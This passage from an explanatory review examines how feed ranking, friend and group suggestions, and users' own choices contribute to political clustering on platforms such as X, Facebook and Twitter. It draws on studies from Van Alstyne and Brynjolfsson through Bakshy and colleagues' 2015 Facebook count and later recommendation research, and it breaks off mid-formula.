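# How feed algorithms and platform structure affect whether users cluster by political leaning

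## What clustering by leaning is and how a platform could cause it

Clustering by leaning is the tendency of social media users to connect with, or see posts from, mostly people with similar politics. It is stronger on some platforms than on others. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales et al., 2021) found that Facebook and Twitter users split into like-minded clusters, while Reddit and Gab (a lightly moderated network much like Twitter) each had a single community, left-leaning on Reddit and right-leaning on Gab.

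Platforms differ in how they pick the posts a user sees, how they suggest new contacts, whether they divide users into communities, and who signs up. Any of these differences could explain clustering by political leaning. So could users' own choices, since people tend to seek out others they agree with, with or without help from software.

### How feeds choose posts

A feed is the stream of posts a user sees on opening a platform. In a ranked feed, software chooses and orders the posts by predicting what the user will respond to. The "For You" feed on X (called Twitter until 2023) is the easiest to follow step by step because the company has released much of its code.

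The software first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that match the user's past interests. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 of these candidate posts in the 2025 version of the code. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen or that are more than 48 hours old. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each remaining post, among other actions, producing 15 probabilities per post in that version. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest.

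The score is S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of response k and wₖ is its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. On these three responses alone, a post with a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 20% of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A second post, with chances of 0.5%, 10% and 40%, scores about 0.37 and ranks lower. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the scores become 0.25 and about 0.33, so the second post ranks higher. Such changes may have less effect across many posts. When Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights to tweets about the 2024 US election, the rank correlation between the old order and the new was 0.995.

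The sum contains no term for politics. Bekavac and Mayer found an optional step in the 2025 code in which X's language model, Grok, labels each post as left, right or neutral, but no filter, multiplier or model input in the release uses the label. The predictions can still introduce a political tilt. In the version that X described in May 2026, a model derived from Grok predicts responses from the user's record of likes, replies and shares. If a user has liked forty posts from the left and two from the right, the model will probably predict a high chance that they will like the next post from the left.

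Facebook's feed works similarly. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page, updated in June 2026, the feed starts with posts from friends, Pages the user follows and groups the user has joined. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, which the system then scores and orders. Another system adds public posts from outside these connections, chosen partly based on what and whom the user has recently followed or liked, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* page.

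A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Facebook users can switch to one, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Few users may switch, though. On X, the For You feed is the default and users have to switch to the feed of followed accounts by hand, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. A chronological feed can also show posts by people the user doesn't follow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that the term usually refers to feeds that include whatever the followed accounts repost.

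Both kinds of feed rely on the follow network, the friend or follower ties that determine whose posts can reach whom. Ranking also matters because nobody reads everything. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The network hardly matters on TikTok because the software picks nearly all the videos. Reddit instead has a group structure, made up of bounded communities called subreddits that users join and leave.

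### Putting a number on a user's politics

Researchers seldom know how a user votes, so they use what the user posts, shares or likes to estimate a leaning score, usually between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Cinelli and colleagues average the leanings of a user's items: xᵢ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₐ)/a, where a is the number of items and each c is one item's leaning. A user who shares four links to news outlets with scores of 0.66, 0.66, −0.33 and 0.33 gets 1.32/4 = 0.33, which is moderately right-leaning.

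The average is convenient but rather crude. A user who shares far-left and far-right outlets equally scores 0, the same as a user who shares only centrist ones. Links that users post to mock count as much as links they recommend, and this method gives no score to users who share no news.

To find clusters, Cinelli and colleagues compute a second average for each user, over the scores of the people the user is in contact with. If the user at 0.33 follows accounts that score 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, this neighbourhood average is 0.3. The account at −0.2 supplies some cross-cutting content, meaning content from, or popular with, people of the opposite leaning. Where users cluster by leaning, those further to the right tend to have neighbourhood averages further to the right.

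### Contact, opinion and feeling

Clustering concerns who is in contact with whom. A population can also diverge in opinion, with people holding views far apart on taxes, abortion or immigration, or become affectively polarised, with people feeling warmly towards their own party and coldly towards the other. Writers use "polarisation" for all three. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) distinguishes them as structural, ideological and affective polarisation. *netseg* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring such things in networks, notes that the literature sometimes conflates segregation with polarisation.

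Clustering, opinions and feelings need separate measures. Researchers use network data to measure clustering. According to *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026), surveys measure opinions with ideology scales or questions about particular policies. They commonly measure feelings with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate how warmly they regard each party. Researchers first saw a steady rise in hostility towards the opposing party in thermometer answers from the American National Election Studies, and *The evolving study of political polarization* treats that finding as the start of affective polarisation as a separate subject.

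Suppose eight people live in a country with two parties. Four support the Left party and four the Right, and each person has two contacts among the other seven.

| Population | Each person's two contacts | Opinion scores, Left and Right | Rating of own and other party, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | Both from own party | −0.1 and +0.1 | 60 and 60 |
| Divergence of opinion only | One from each party | −0.9 and +0.9 | 60 and 60 |
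| Affective polarisation only | One from each party | −0.1 and +0.1 | 90 and 10 |

In the top row, people nearly agree and bear each other no ill will, but they never meet. In the middle row, opponents meet daily and remain civil. In the bottom row, people mix freely and differ over very little, but they cannot stand each other. Real populations are less tidy, but disagreement and animosity are still only moderately related, according to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, in part because groups can disagree about solutions without hating each other.

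Evidence for one of the three is therefore not evidence for the others. Sadiq and Shukla (2026), in *Consensus or conflict?*, reviewed 60 studies of recommender systems (software that picks items for users). They found more extensive and more direct evidence that these systems shape what people see than that they polarise opinions.

### Four routes from design to clustering

The most familiar suspected cause is the feed's selection of posts. A user might follow 60 accounts on their own side and 40 on the other, and read 30 of the 100 posts that these accounts publish in a day. A chronological feed would show this user about 12 posts from the other side. A ranked feed that predicts more likes for posts from the user's own side might show three. The user follows the same accounts in both cases, and only their exposure differs. When personalised software narrows what a user sees in this way,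 the result is called a filter bubble.

Platforms also suggest whom to follow and which groups to join. Facebook recommends Pages and groups, and X places account recommendations between posts in the For You feed. If these suggestions favour people and groups similar to those the user already has, each one the user accepts makes their network a little more uniform. Posts from the new accounts and groups can then appear in every later feed, including a chronological one, so the effect remains if the user switches ranking off.

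Bounded groups can lose their minorities without any personalised software. Suppose a political forum starts with 60 members on the left and 40 on the right. Posts from the right are poorly received, and each month one in ten of the remaining right-leaning members leaves, while everybody else stays. After a year about 11 of them remain, and the left's share of the forum has risen from 60% to 84%. Voting systems that hide unpopular posts, or moderators from the majority side, could speed up the departures.

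Finally, a whole platform may attract one side through its rules on speech, its owner's reputation or its early users. Researchers use the term "platform sorting" for the movement of users towards platforms where others share their politics. The method of the two averages can miss it, because on a platform where nearly everybody leans right, the neighbourhood average is much the same for every user. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Reddit and Gab, where the lack of opposing clusters may mean that they were observing the inside of a single echo chamber.

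In this literature, an echo chamber is a cluster in which like-minded users repeatedly reinforce one another's views. Unlike with a filter bubble, relations between people sustain it, so one could exist on a mailing list or in a village pub. Clustering alone does not make an echo chamber, because like-minded contacts might talk only about football.

### The rival explanation

Users may sort themselves. People tend to prefer information that fits the attitudes they already hold, which psychologists call selective exposure. They also tend to form ties with people similar to themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and they did so long before computers. Friends often come from the same town, university or church, and these often lean one way politically. Even if a platform only let users import their acquaintances and showed them every post in chronological order, a good deal of clustering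 would carry over from life offline.

Users' own choices can also produce the same clustering as each of the four routes. Users scroll past opponents' posts, follow like-minded accounts without prompting, quit groups that annoy them and leave platforms whose owners they dislike. The dispute is therefore over how much clustering would remain if the same people used a platform with a different design.

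### Why the cause is hard to establish

Users' choices and a platform's design reinforce each other. Suppose a user is twice as likely to click on a left-leaning post as on a right-leaning one, and the feed sets each day's mix in proportion to the previous day's clicks. If the feed starts evenly balanced, two thirds of the user's clicks go to left-leaning posts, so two thirds of the posts lean left on the second day. The share rises to four fifths on the third day and eight ninths on the fourth, although the user's taste hasn't changed and the software contains no political rule. If the feed had stayed even, a third of the clicks would still have gone to right-leaning posts, and a user without a preference would have kept the feed even. It therefore makes little sense to attribute the whole shift to either the user or the design.

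Real feeds also use other signals and do not necessarily escalate like this. Sadiq and Shukla think feedback can widen exposure as well as narrow it, and only some of their 60 studies contained direct evidence of the loop. Narayanan similarly attributes many effects of platforms in general to people and algorithms acting on each other.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one does not fully isolate the effect of ranking, because past ranking also influenced the chronological feed. The chronological feed draws on accounts the user has followed over years, some of which they found through the platform's suggestions or the ranked feed.

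Platforms are hard to compare because they differ in their users, in the topics people discuss and in the data available to researchers. Cinelli and colleagues could see who follows whom on Twitter, but on Facebook they had to treat two users as connected if both had commented on the same post, which might link people who were arguing with each other. The choice of outcome also matters. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found several studies in which social media diversified people's news diets, and consistent reports that social networks contain ideologically uniform clusters. Both can be true of the same user, whose friends may all vote the same way while the feed shows links from many outlets.

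Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, describe the limits of each research method. Records of follows and shares cover millions of people but can show only correlations, and they often don't include what users saw. Researchers can test a recommender with automated accounts that imitate users, but it is uncertain how far the results apply to real people. Volunteers who let researchers track their browsing are not typical users, and the tracking misses much of what people do on phones. Simulations can vary one part of a design at a time, but they rely on assumptions that often go unchecked.

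X's published code is not enough for outsiders to reproduce its feed. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points at which the running code depends on something missing from the release, including the ranking model. All 30 ranking weights in the release were set to zero, as placeholders for values that X kept elsewhere. X published weights in August 2026, which lets outsiders redo the weighted sum, but the probabilities that go into it still come from the production model. The European Union's Digital Services Act may allow more access, since it entitles vetted researchers to non-public data on the risks that platforms create. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

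Randomised experiments come closest to separating the feed's effect from the user's. A platform randomly assigns some people to a different feed, and any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, is caused by the feed. Such experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, which few researchers get. Participants also keep the contacts, groups and platform they had at the start, so the experiments test the feed's selection of posts and barely test the other three routes.

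## Early warnings and Facebook's first count of what the feed removes, 1996 to 2015

Before today's social media existed, scholars predicted that people would cluster online. In *Electronic Communities*, first presented at a conference in December 1996, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) described how this might happen. Geography gives people a mixed set of neighbours. Computer networks let people connect across any distance, but each person still has time for only a limited number of others. People who prefer to spend that time with others like themselves will therefore replace some of their mixed local contacts with distant people who are more like them.

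They illustrated this with a small model of twelve agents of three types. Each agent can keep only a few contacts, and an index measures how separate the communities are, from 0 (every agent belongs to every community) to 1 (no two communities share a member). When agents could reach only their neighbours, the index was 0.35. When they could reach everybody and sought out their own type, it rose to 1. Even a mild preference had a large effect. With two contacts each, agents with no preference produced an index of 0.49, while agents who kept one contact for their own type produced 0.84. Extra contacts did not reduce the separation if agents used them for their own type.

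The forecast depends on what people want. If they want more variety than their home town offers, the same technology brings them into contact with a wider range of people, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stressed that splitting was not inevitable. Their examples also went beyond politics, covering particle physicists, wine lovers and Star Trek fans as well as militia groups. They noted that Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian discussion groups were as divided online as the communities were offline.

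Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, applied the idea to politics in *Republic.com* (2001). Nicholas Negroponte of MIT had described a "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to each reader's tastes, and Sunstein considered how such filtering would affect a democracy. He feared that liberals would read mostly liberals and conservatives mostly conservatives, and that both would lose the chance encounters with other views that newspapers, workplaces and streets provide. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) later tested the first of these fears.

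Sunstein also expected group polarisation. When people who already lean one way discuss a subject among themselves, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view, because they hear few arguments against it and want the group's approval. His warning therefore made claims about both people's contact with opposing views and their opinions, but the early studies tested only the claim about contact. Eszter Hargittai, who studies how people use the internet, found the book interesting but complained in Crooked Timber's *Cross-ideological conversations among bloggers* (2005) that it offered no systematic evidence.

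In these accounts people do the filtering themselves, but in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) the internet activist Eli Pariser blamed software. He argued that Google and Facebook infer from past clicks what each user likes and leave out much of the rest. The user never learns what is missing, whereas Sunstein's reader knows which newspapers he has not bought. Pariser's best-known example came from friends who searched Google for "Egypt". One saw prominent links to the revolution of 2011, then under way, while another's first page had none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people of differing politics search for terms such as "Obamacare" and found only minor differences, none of which seemed political. Both tests involved too few people to settle much either way, and neither examined the Facebook feed.

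### Blog links, retweets and mentions

The first measurements were of blogs. Adamic and Glance (2005), in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election*, followed 40 leading political blogs for the two months before the election and recorded how often they referred to one another. They also mapped the blogrolls, or sidebar lists of links to other blogs, of more than 1,000 blogs on a single day. Blogs linked mainly to others on their own side, and conservative blogs linked to each other more often and more densely than liberal ones did. Hargittai and two colleagues had begun a similar test before this result appeared, and they published a supporting finding in 2007.

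Bloggers compiled blogrolls by hand, with no feed ranking the blogs for them, so this kind of clustering does not require a personalised feed. Blogrolls don't show whether readers clustered too, because they record authors' recommendations and the audience may read different things.

*Political Polarization on Twitter* (Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2011) compared retweets with mentions. A retweet passes someone else's post on to one's own followers, usually as an endorsement, while a mention names or addresses another user. The researchers collected about 250,000 tweets with political hashtags, posted by more than 45,000 users in the six weeks before the 2010 US congressional elections. They drew one network of who retweeted whom and another of who mentioned whom, and used an algorithm to divide each into two clusters based only on the links. Two of the researchers then read the tweets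 of 1,000 randomly chosen users and labelled each user left, right or undecidable.

In the retweet network, 93% of the users in one cluster were on the right and 80% of those in the other were on the left. In the mention network, more than 97% of users were in a single cluster, of whom 52% were on the right and 40% on the left.

Conover and colleagues checked the split with modularity, the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected if links fell at random. Modularity was 0.48 for retweets and 0.17 for mentions. Random networks can also show some modularity, so the researchers shuffled each network's links 1,000 times for comparison. The retweet figure was 11 standard deviations above the average for the shuffled networks, and the mention figure was only 2 above.

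They also compared the number of links across the political divide with the number expected if politics played no part in whom people retweet or mention. Left-leaning users retweeted right-leaning users at 3% of the expected number, and right-leaning users mentioned left-leaning users at 77%. In an evenly split population, 50 out of every 100 retweets of right-leaning users' posts would be expected to come from the left, and 50 out of every 100 mentions by right-leaning users would be expected to go to the left. At the observed ratios, the counts would be one or two retweets and about 38 mentions.

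Conover and colleagues attributed the mixing partly to people who deliberately posted under the other side's hashtags. Nearly 30% of the tweets under #p2, a progressive tag, came from right-leaning users. Left-leaning users were unlikely to retweet such posts but might reply to them. Many of the messages were disparaging, and the researchers warned that these exchanges might harden people's views.

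Twitter still showed posts in chronological order in 2010, so a ranked feed cannot have caused the split in retweets. The study's findings apply more narrowly than they first appear to, because its users cared enough about politics to tag their tweets. The researchers also did not have the follow network, so they could see whom users endorsed but not whose posts they read. The same users looked divided by retweets but mixed by another kind of contact, so a claim that a platform is segregated has to specify the kind of contact.

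### The segregation index

Links and retweets come from people who publish something. Gentzkow and Shapiro, two economists at the University of Chicago, looked at readers instead, with a measure from research on racial segregation. For each news outlet they computed the share of visitors who are conservative, leaving out people who call themselves neither conservative nor liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share over the outlets the person visits. The segregation index, which they call the isolation index, is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals:

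S = Σⱼ (consⱼ/cons)(consⱼ/visitsⱼ) − Σⱼ (libⱼ/lib)(consⱼ/visitsⱼ)

Here consⱼ and libⱼ are the visits that conservatives and liberals make to outlet j, visitsⱼ is their sum, and cons and lib are each group's total visits across all outlets. The index is 0 if both groups use the same outlets in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no outlets in common.

Suppose two outlets have 100 visitors each. The first has 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and the second has 20 conservatives and 80 liberals. Of the 100 conservatives, 80 visit the first outlet, where the conservative share is 0.8, and 20 visit the second, where it is 0.2. Their average exposure to conservatives is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For liberals it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The index is the difference, 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

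The index also measures the proportion of cross-party meetings lost when people use different outlets. If each visitor met one random visitor to the same outlet, 32% of the meetings would be cross-party, compared with 50% if everybody used a single outlet, so the index is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36.

Gentzkow and Shapiro used 2009 audience data for 119 news and opinion sites. The average conservative's exposure to conservatives was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, is their index of ideological segregation. They compared it with survey data on offline media use and on the people respondents knew.

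| Setting | Segregation index, in points |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Clubs and other voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

A later summary by the Benton Institute gives 4.7 for magazines and 4.8 for local newspapers, but the ranking of online news does not change. The economists found no evidence that online segregation had grown since 2004.

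Conservatives made up more than 98% of the audience of rushlimbaugh.com, the site of a conservative radio host. But such extreme sites drew few visits, while the four largest news sites, all with fairly mixed audiences, received more than half of visits. Most people who visited an extreme site also visited other sites. Readers of rushlimbaugh.com, for example, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site.

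These figures are evidence against Sunstein's forecast as a description of news reading in 2009. They are weaker evidence about social media, because Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded Twitter on the grounds that it offers no news of its own. Counting by site may also hide differences, since a liberal and a conservative can read different articles in the same paper. To check this, they looked at the 2007 Virginia Tech shootings and the 2008 presidential election, when most readers presumably followed the same story. The index was, if anything, lower than usual.

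The comparison with offline life is less secure. The survey counted only family members, neighbours or colleagues who respondents were fairly sure were *strongly* liberal or conservative, whereas the online figures also count people who lean only somewhat. Leaving out milder acquaintances may have made offline circles look more divided than they were. In line with the 2009 figures, however, *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) used party registration records and found more segregation offline than on Twitter among both Republicans and Democrats. Offline and online isolation were also correlated, which fits the idea that people bring some of their clustering with them to a platform.

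### What Facebook's feed removed

Facebook's own researchers could observe a ranked feed, which none of these earlier studies could do. In 2015 *Science* published their count of what the feed removes. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, covered 10.1 million active American users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles. Adamic had mapped the political blogs ten years earlier.

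The data covered links that users shared between July 2014 and January 2015. A classifier separated hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport, entertainment and travel. The researchers kept about 226,000 hard news stories that at least 20 users with a declared affiliation had shared. They scored each story by averaging the politics of those who shared it. If three liberals (−1 each), one moderate (0) and one conservative (+1) share a story, it scores −0.4. Stories from Fox News averaged +0.80 and those from the Huffington Post −0.65. A neutrally written report can therefore score as conservative if mostly conservatives share it.

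They followed these stories through three stages. Friends shared a story in 3.8 billion cases, it appeared on the user's screen in 903 million, and the user clicked on it in 59 million. As a baseline, they calculated what people would encounter if posts came from random users. The table gives the percentage of hard news that was cross-cutting at each stage, taken from the researchers' own summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015).

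| Hard news | Cross-cutting share, liberals | Cross-cutting share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

The article itself gives 24% and 35% for friends' posts, a small difference that matters only because the loss from ranking is also small.

The largest drop for liberals, 22 points, comes before any ranking, and conservatives lose 6 points at the same stage. The two groups had similar proportions of friends from the other side. Among friends who declared an affiliation, the median was 20% for liberals and 18% for conservatives. But liberals had fewer friends who shared the other side's news.

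Ranking then lowers the cross-cutting share by about one percentage point for each group. In relative terms, Bakshy and colleagues found that a cross-cutting story from a friend was 8% less likely than a like-minded one to reach a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. For example, if a liberal's friends share 77 like-minded stories and 23 cross-cutting ones, and each like-minded story has a 25% chance of being seen, each cross-cutting story has a 23% chance. The user sees about 19 like-minded and 5 cross-cutting stories, so the cross-cutting share falls from 23% to just under 22%.

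Users' clicks narrowed the mix further. After adjustment for each story's position in the feed, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, and liberals were 6% less likely. Total isolation was rare among people whose friends had shared at least one story of each kind. Of these people, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting story and 54% clicked on one. For like-minded stories, the figures were 99% and 87%.

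A summary that *Science* printed with the article gives much larger losses than the researchers found, roughly 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking.

### Whether choice outweighed ranking

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure to challenging content more than algorithms did. Their estimates support this for conservatives but not for liberals. Ranking reduced the relative chance of seeing a cross-cutting story by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals, while choice reduced the chance of clicking on one by 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. In the table, the cross-cutting share of liberals' stories falls more at the click (two points) than at ranking (one point), but the drop at the click reflects a story's position as well as the user's taste, and a difference this small could be due to rounding.

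Critics first attacked the sample. In *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) highlighted figures from the supplementary materials. Only 9% of adult American users stated a political affiliation, and the Facebook researchers could place 46% of those answers on a scale from liberal to conservative, which leaves about 4% of users. They also required people to log in on at least four days a week, which excluded about 30% of users. People who state their politics probably treat political news differently from other users, so the way the researchers chose their sample bears on the behaviour they were measuring.

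Bakshy and colleagues replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their subjects made up 25% of active American adults on the site. The two percentages have different bases. If 10.1 million people were a quarter of active users, there were about 40 million active users, far fewer than all American adults with an account. The reply also confirmed that the group was unusual. About 31% of active men declared a political affiliation, compared with 22% of active women, and frequent users did so more often than others.

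A preliminary analysis in the same reply found that people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage. The study may therefore exaggerate how narrow the news was for Facebook users in general. The sample's effect on the comparison between choice and ranking is less clear, because keen partisans may avoid the other side's stories more often but also give the ranking software clearer signals of what they like.

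The researchers later narrowed their claim. In the version published online in May, they wrote that they "conclusively establish" the greater role of choice on Facebook. In the June print version, they dropped "conclusively" and limited the conclusion to "the population under study".

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan thought that comparing the algorithm's effect with that of users' choices made no sense. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), he wrote that users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, so the two act in sequence and their effects add up. He compared the study to research on coal miners who smoke, where finding that one hazard is worse does not excuse the other. The objection is right about blame and about what users finally read, but researchers can still measure how much the mix changes at each stage, and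 the table gives those measurements.

The stages are not independent, however, because past clicks affect the ranking, and the ranking affects later clicks by determining a story's position. By Sandvig's account of the supplementary figures, a link at the top of the feed was about 10 to 15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. Bakshy and colleagues rightly removed this effect from their estimate of choice, but their estimate of ranking covers only whether a story appeared on screen. If the feed tended to place cross-cutting stories lower among those that appeared, neither estimate includes the clicks lost that way. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, considered the effect of position on clicks the study's most important finding.

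Outsiders could not check how the feed chose its stories. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which also funded the study. They said the company placed no restrictions on design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review, and they released code and aggregate data. Repeating the count still required Facebook's records, and researchers repeated it with the company only for the 2020 election.

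The most serious difficulty concerns the friend network, the stage with the largest loss. Bakshy and colleagues treated this network as something users bring to the feed, and noted that Facebook friendships mostly reflect school, family, work and social life. But Facebook also suggests friends through its People You May Know feature. Messing, who left the company in 2020, acknowledged the problem in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). Messing wrote that the conclusion that choice mattered more than algorithms had ignored both the possible influence of friend recommendations and how far a site's interface structures what people do there.

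Omitting friend suggestions could change the result even if they had only a modest effect. For liberals, the share of cross-cutting news falls by 22 points between random users and friends, and ranking lowers it by one more. If suggested friends accounted for a twentieth of the larger drop, they would have removed about as much cross-cutting news as ranking did. Much of the drop would probably exist without them, since people's offline circles were already more divided than their news reading in Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures. The 2015 article does not report how many friendships began with a suggestion from Facebook, so its count cannot separate the friends people already had from those the platform helped them find.

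## Suggested friends and groups, 2016 to 2026

Facebook's 2015 count did not include friend suggestions, which can change the network that supplies a user's feed over the years. When a user accepts a suggestion, the new friend's contacts become candidates for the next one. On X, the ranked feed adds to this loop because users follow some of the accounts it shows them.

How much the loop sorts people by politics depends on how platforms choose their suggestions. In the explanations they publish in 2026, Meta, X and LinkedIn list shared connections and common interests as key criteria, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

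### Why shared friends can carry politics

Suppose a population has two equal camps, and everyone draws 70% of their friends from their own camp. A randomly chosen friend of a user's randomly chosen friend is then in the user's camp with probability 0.58. Either both friendships stay within the camp (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or the first crosses to the other camp and the second crosses back (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

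That is more than the 0.50 for a random stranger but less than the 0.70 among the user's existing friends. A user with 70 like-minded friends out of 100 who accepts ten such suggestions ends up with about 76 out of 110, or 69%. Suggestions picked this way would slightly reduce the clustering.

However, platforms tend to put candidates with many shared friends first. Suppose the population has 2,000 people with 100 friends each. On average, a user shares 5.8 friends with a stranger from their own camp and 4.2 with a stranger from the other camp. The gap is much larger at the top of the list, where about 66 strangers from the user's own camp and about 11 from the other share ten or more friends with the user, so 86% of these candidates are like-minded.

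| Friends from own camp | Friends of friends, picked at random | Strangers with ten or more shared friends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% from own camp | 61% from own camp |
| 70% | 58% | 86% |
| 80% | 68% | 99% |

No row uses any information about politics. Ranking by shared friends leaves the political mix about the same in a mildly divided network, but nearly removes people from the other side in a more divided one. The last column assumes that friendships form independently of one another, apart from people's preference for their own camp. Real friendships also form at schools and workplaces, and a politically mixed workplace would give a user many friends in common with people on the other side.

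### What "Who to Follow" did to Twitter

Twitter began suggesting accounts on 30 July 2010, in a box called "Who to Follow" that showed three at a time, often friends of friends. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the week-long rollout. Average new follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions probably caused most of the increase.

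The network also became more tightly knit. The share of new follows between users who already had a contact in common rose from 72% before the launch to 75% after it, and the median number of shared contacts per new follow rose from five to seven. Suggestions based on shared friends would be expected to have this effect, and the right-hand column of the table matters when they do.

Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before, and those with fewer than 10,000 about 15% faster. Su and colleagues proved that a simple friend-of-friend recommender suggests each account roughly in proportion to its number of followers, which should raise every account's daily growth rate by the same number of percentage points. But large accounts normally grow more slowly, at about 0.1% a day compared with 0.3% for those with a few hundred followers, so an extra 0.05 points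 from suggestions would raise the large account's growth rate by half and the smaller one's by a sixth. Users also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

Su and colleagues did not measure political leaning. The shift towards popular accounts could reduce clustering if both sides follow the same footballers and singers, or increase it if the popular accounts are partisan commentators. Some of the extra follows would have happened later without the suggestions. The suggestions launched only weeks before Conover and colleagues collected tweets about the 2010 elections, so they had little time to produce the split that Conover's team found in retweets.

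Su's thesis, *Recommendation systems on social networks* (2018), describes a randomised experiment on Who to Follow that drastically changed individual users' networks. In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), the effects of suggestions persisted after the recommender stopped, partly because the suggested ties had changed which ties people later formed by themselves.

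### Extremist groups on Facebook

Facebook suggests groups as well as friends. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. According to her presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

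Facebook could presumably see from its own records how people reached a group, which outsiders could not. The figure is therefore good evidence that suggestions were the main route into these groups, but weaker evidence of how many members they added. For example, if 1,000 people joined extremist groups, 640 of them through a suggestion, and half of those 640 would have found the groups through a search or a friend anyway, the suggestions added 320 members. Su and colleagues raise the same problem with counting clicks on a "Follow" button.

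The Journal article also doesn't give the share of joins to other kinds of groups that came from suggestions. If it was 64% for gardening groups too, the tools were driving people into groups in general, not extremist ones in particular. The 64% figure doesn't show what the joiners believed beforehand or whether the groups changed their minds. Other employees said the problem was not unique to Germany.

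Suggestions could also bring people together. Data scientists in a Facebook task force called Common Ground found that some groups, often built around hobbies, connected people of different backgrounds constructively. One of the team's ideas was to suggest a wider range of groups than people would usually come across. The team warned that its proposals might reduce engagement, and Facebook later disbanded the team.

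In February 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company tried not to recommend groups that were polarising or broke its rules. Before that year's US election it temporarily stopped suggesting groups on political and social issues, according to *Facebook quietly suspended political group recommendations ahead of the US presidential election*. Facebook also announced that its recommendation tools would no longer suggest political groups. Mozilla reported this change in *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook* and expected that some political groups would still be recommended. Ending the suggestions does not remove people who joined through them, though members do leave over time. In 2026 Facebook still suggests friends through People You May Know.

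### A model in which nobody avoids disagreement

Researchers simulate how a platform's network would look after years of different suggestions, because they cannot learn this by observing one platform. Many models produce clustering by assuming that people seek out those who agree with them. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, tested whether suggestions based only on shared friends could also produce it. Dantas Franco and colleagues, including Santos, later extended the model, and the settings below come from their version.

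The simulated users each have an opinion, which can be positive or negative, and a set of friends. In every round, each user receives one new friend. The chance that user i receives user j is proportional to

[cᵢⱼ(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

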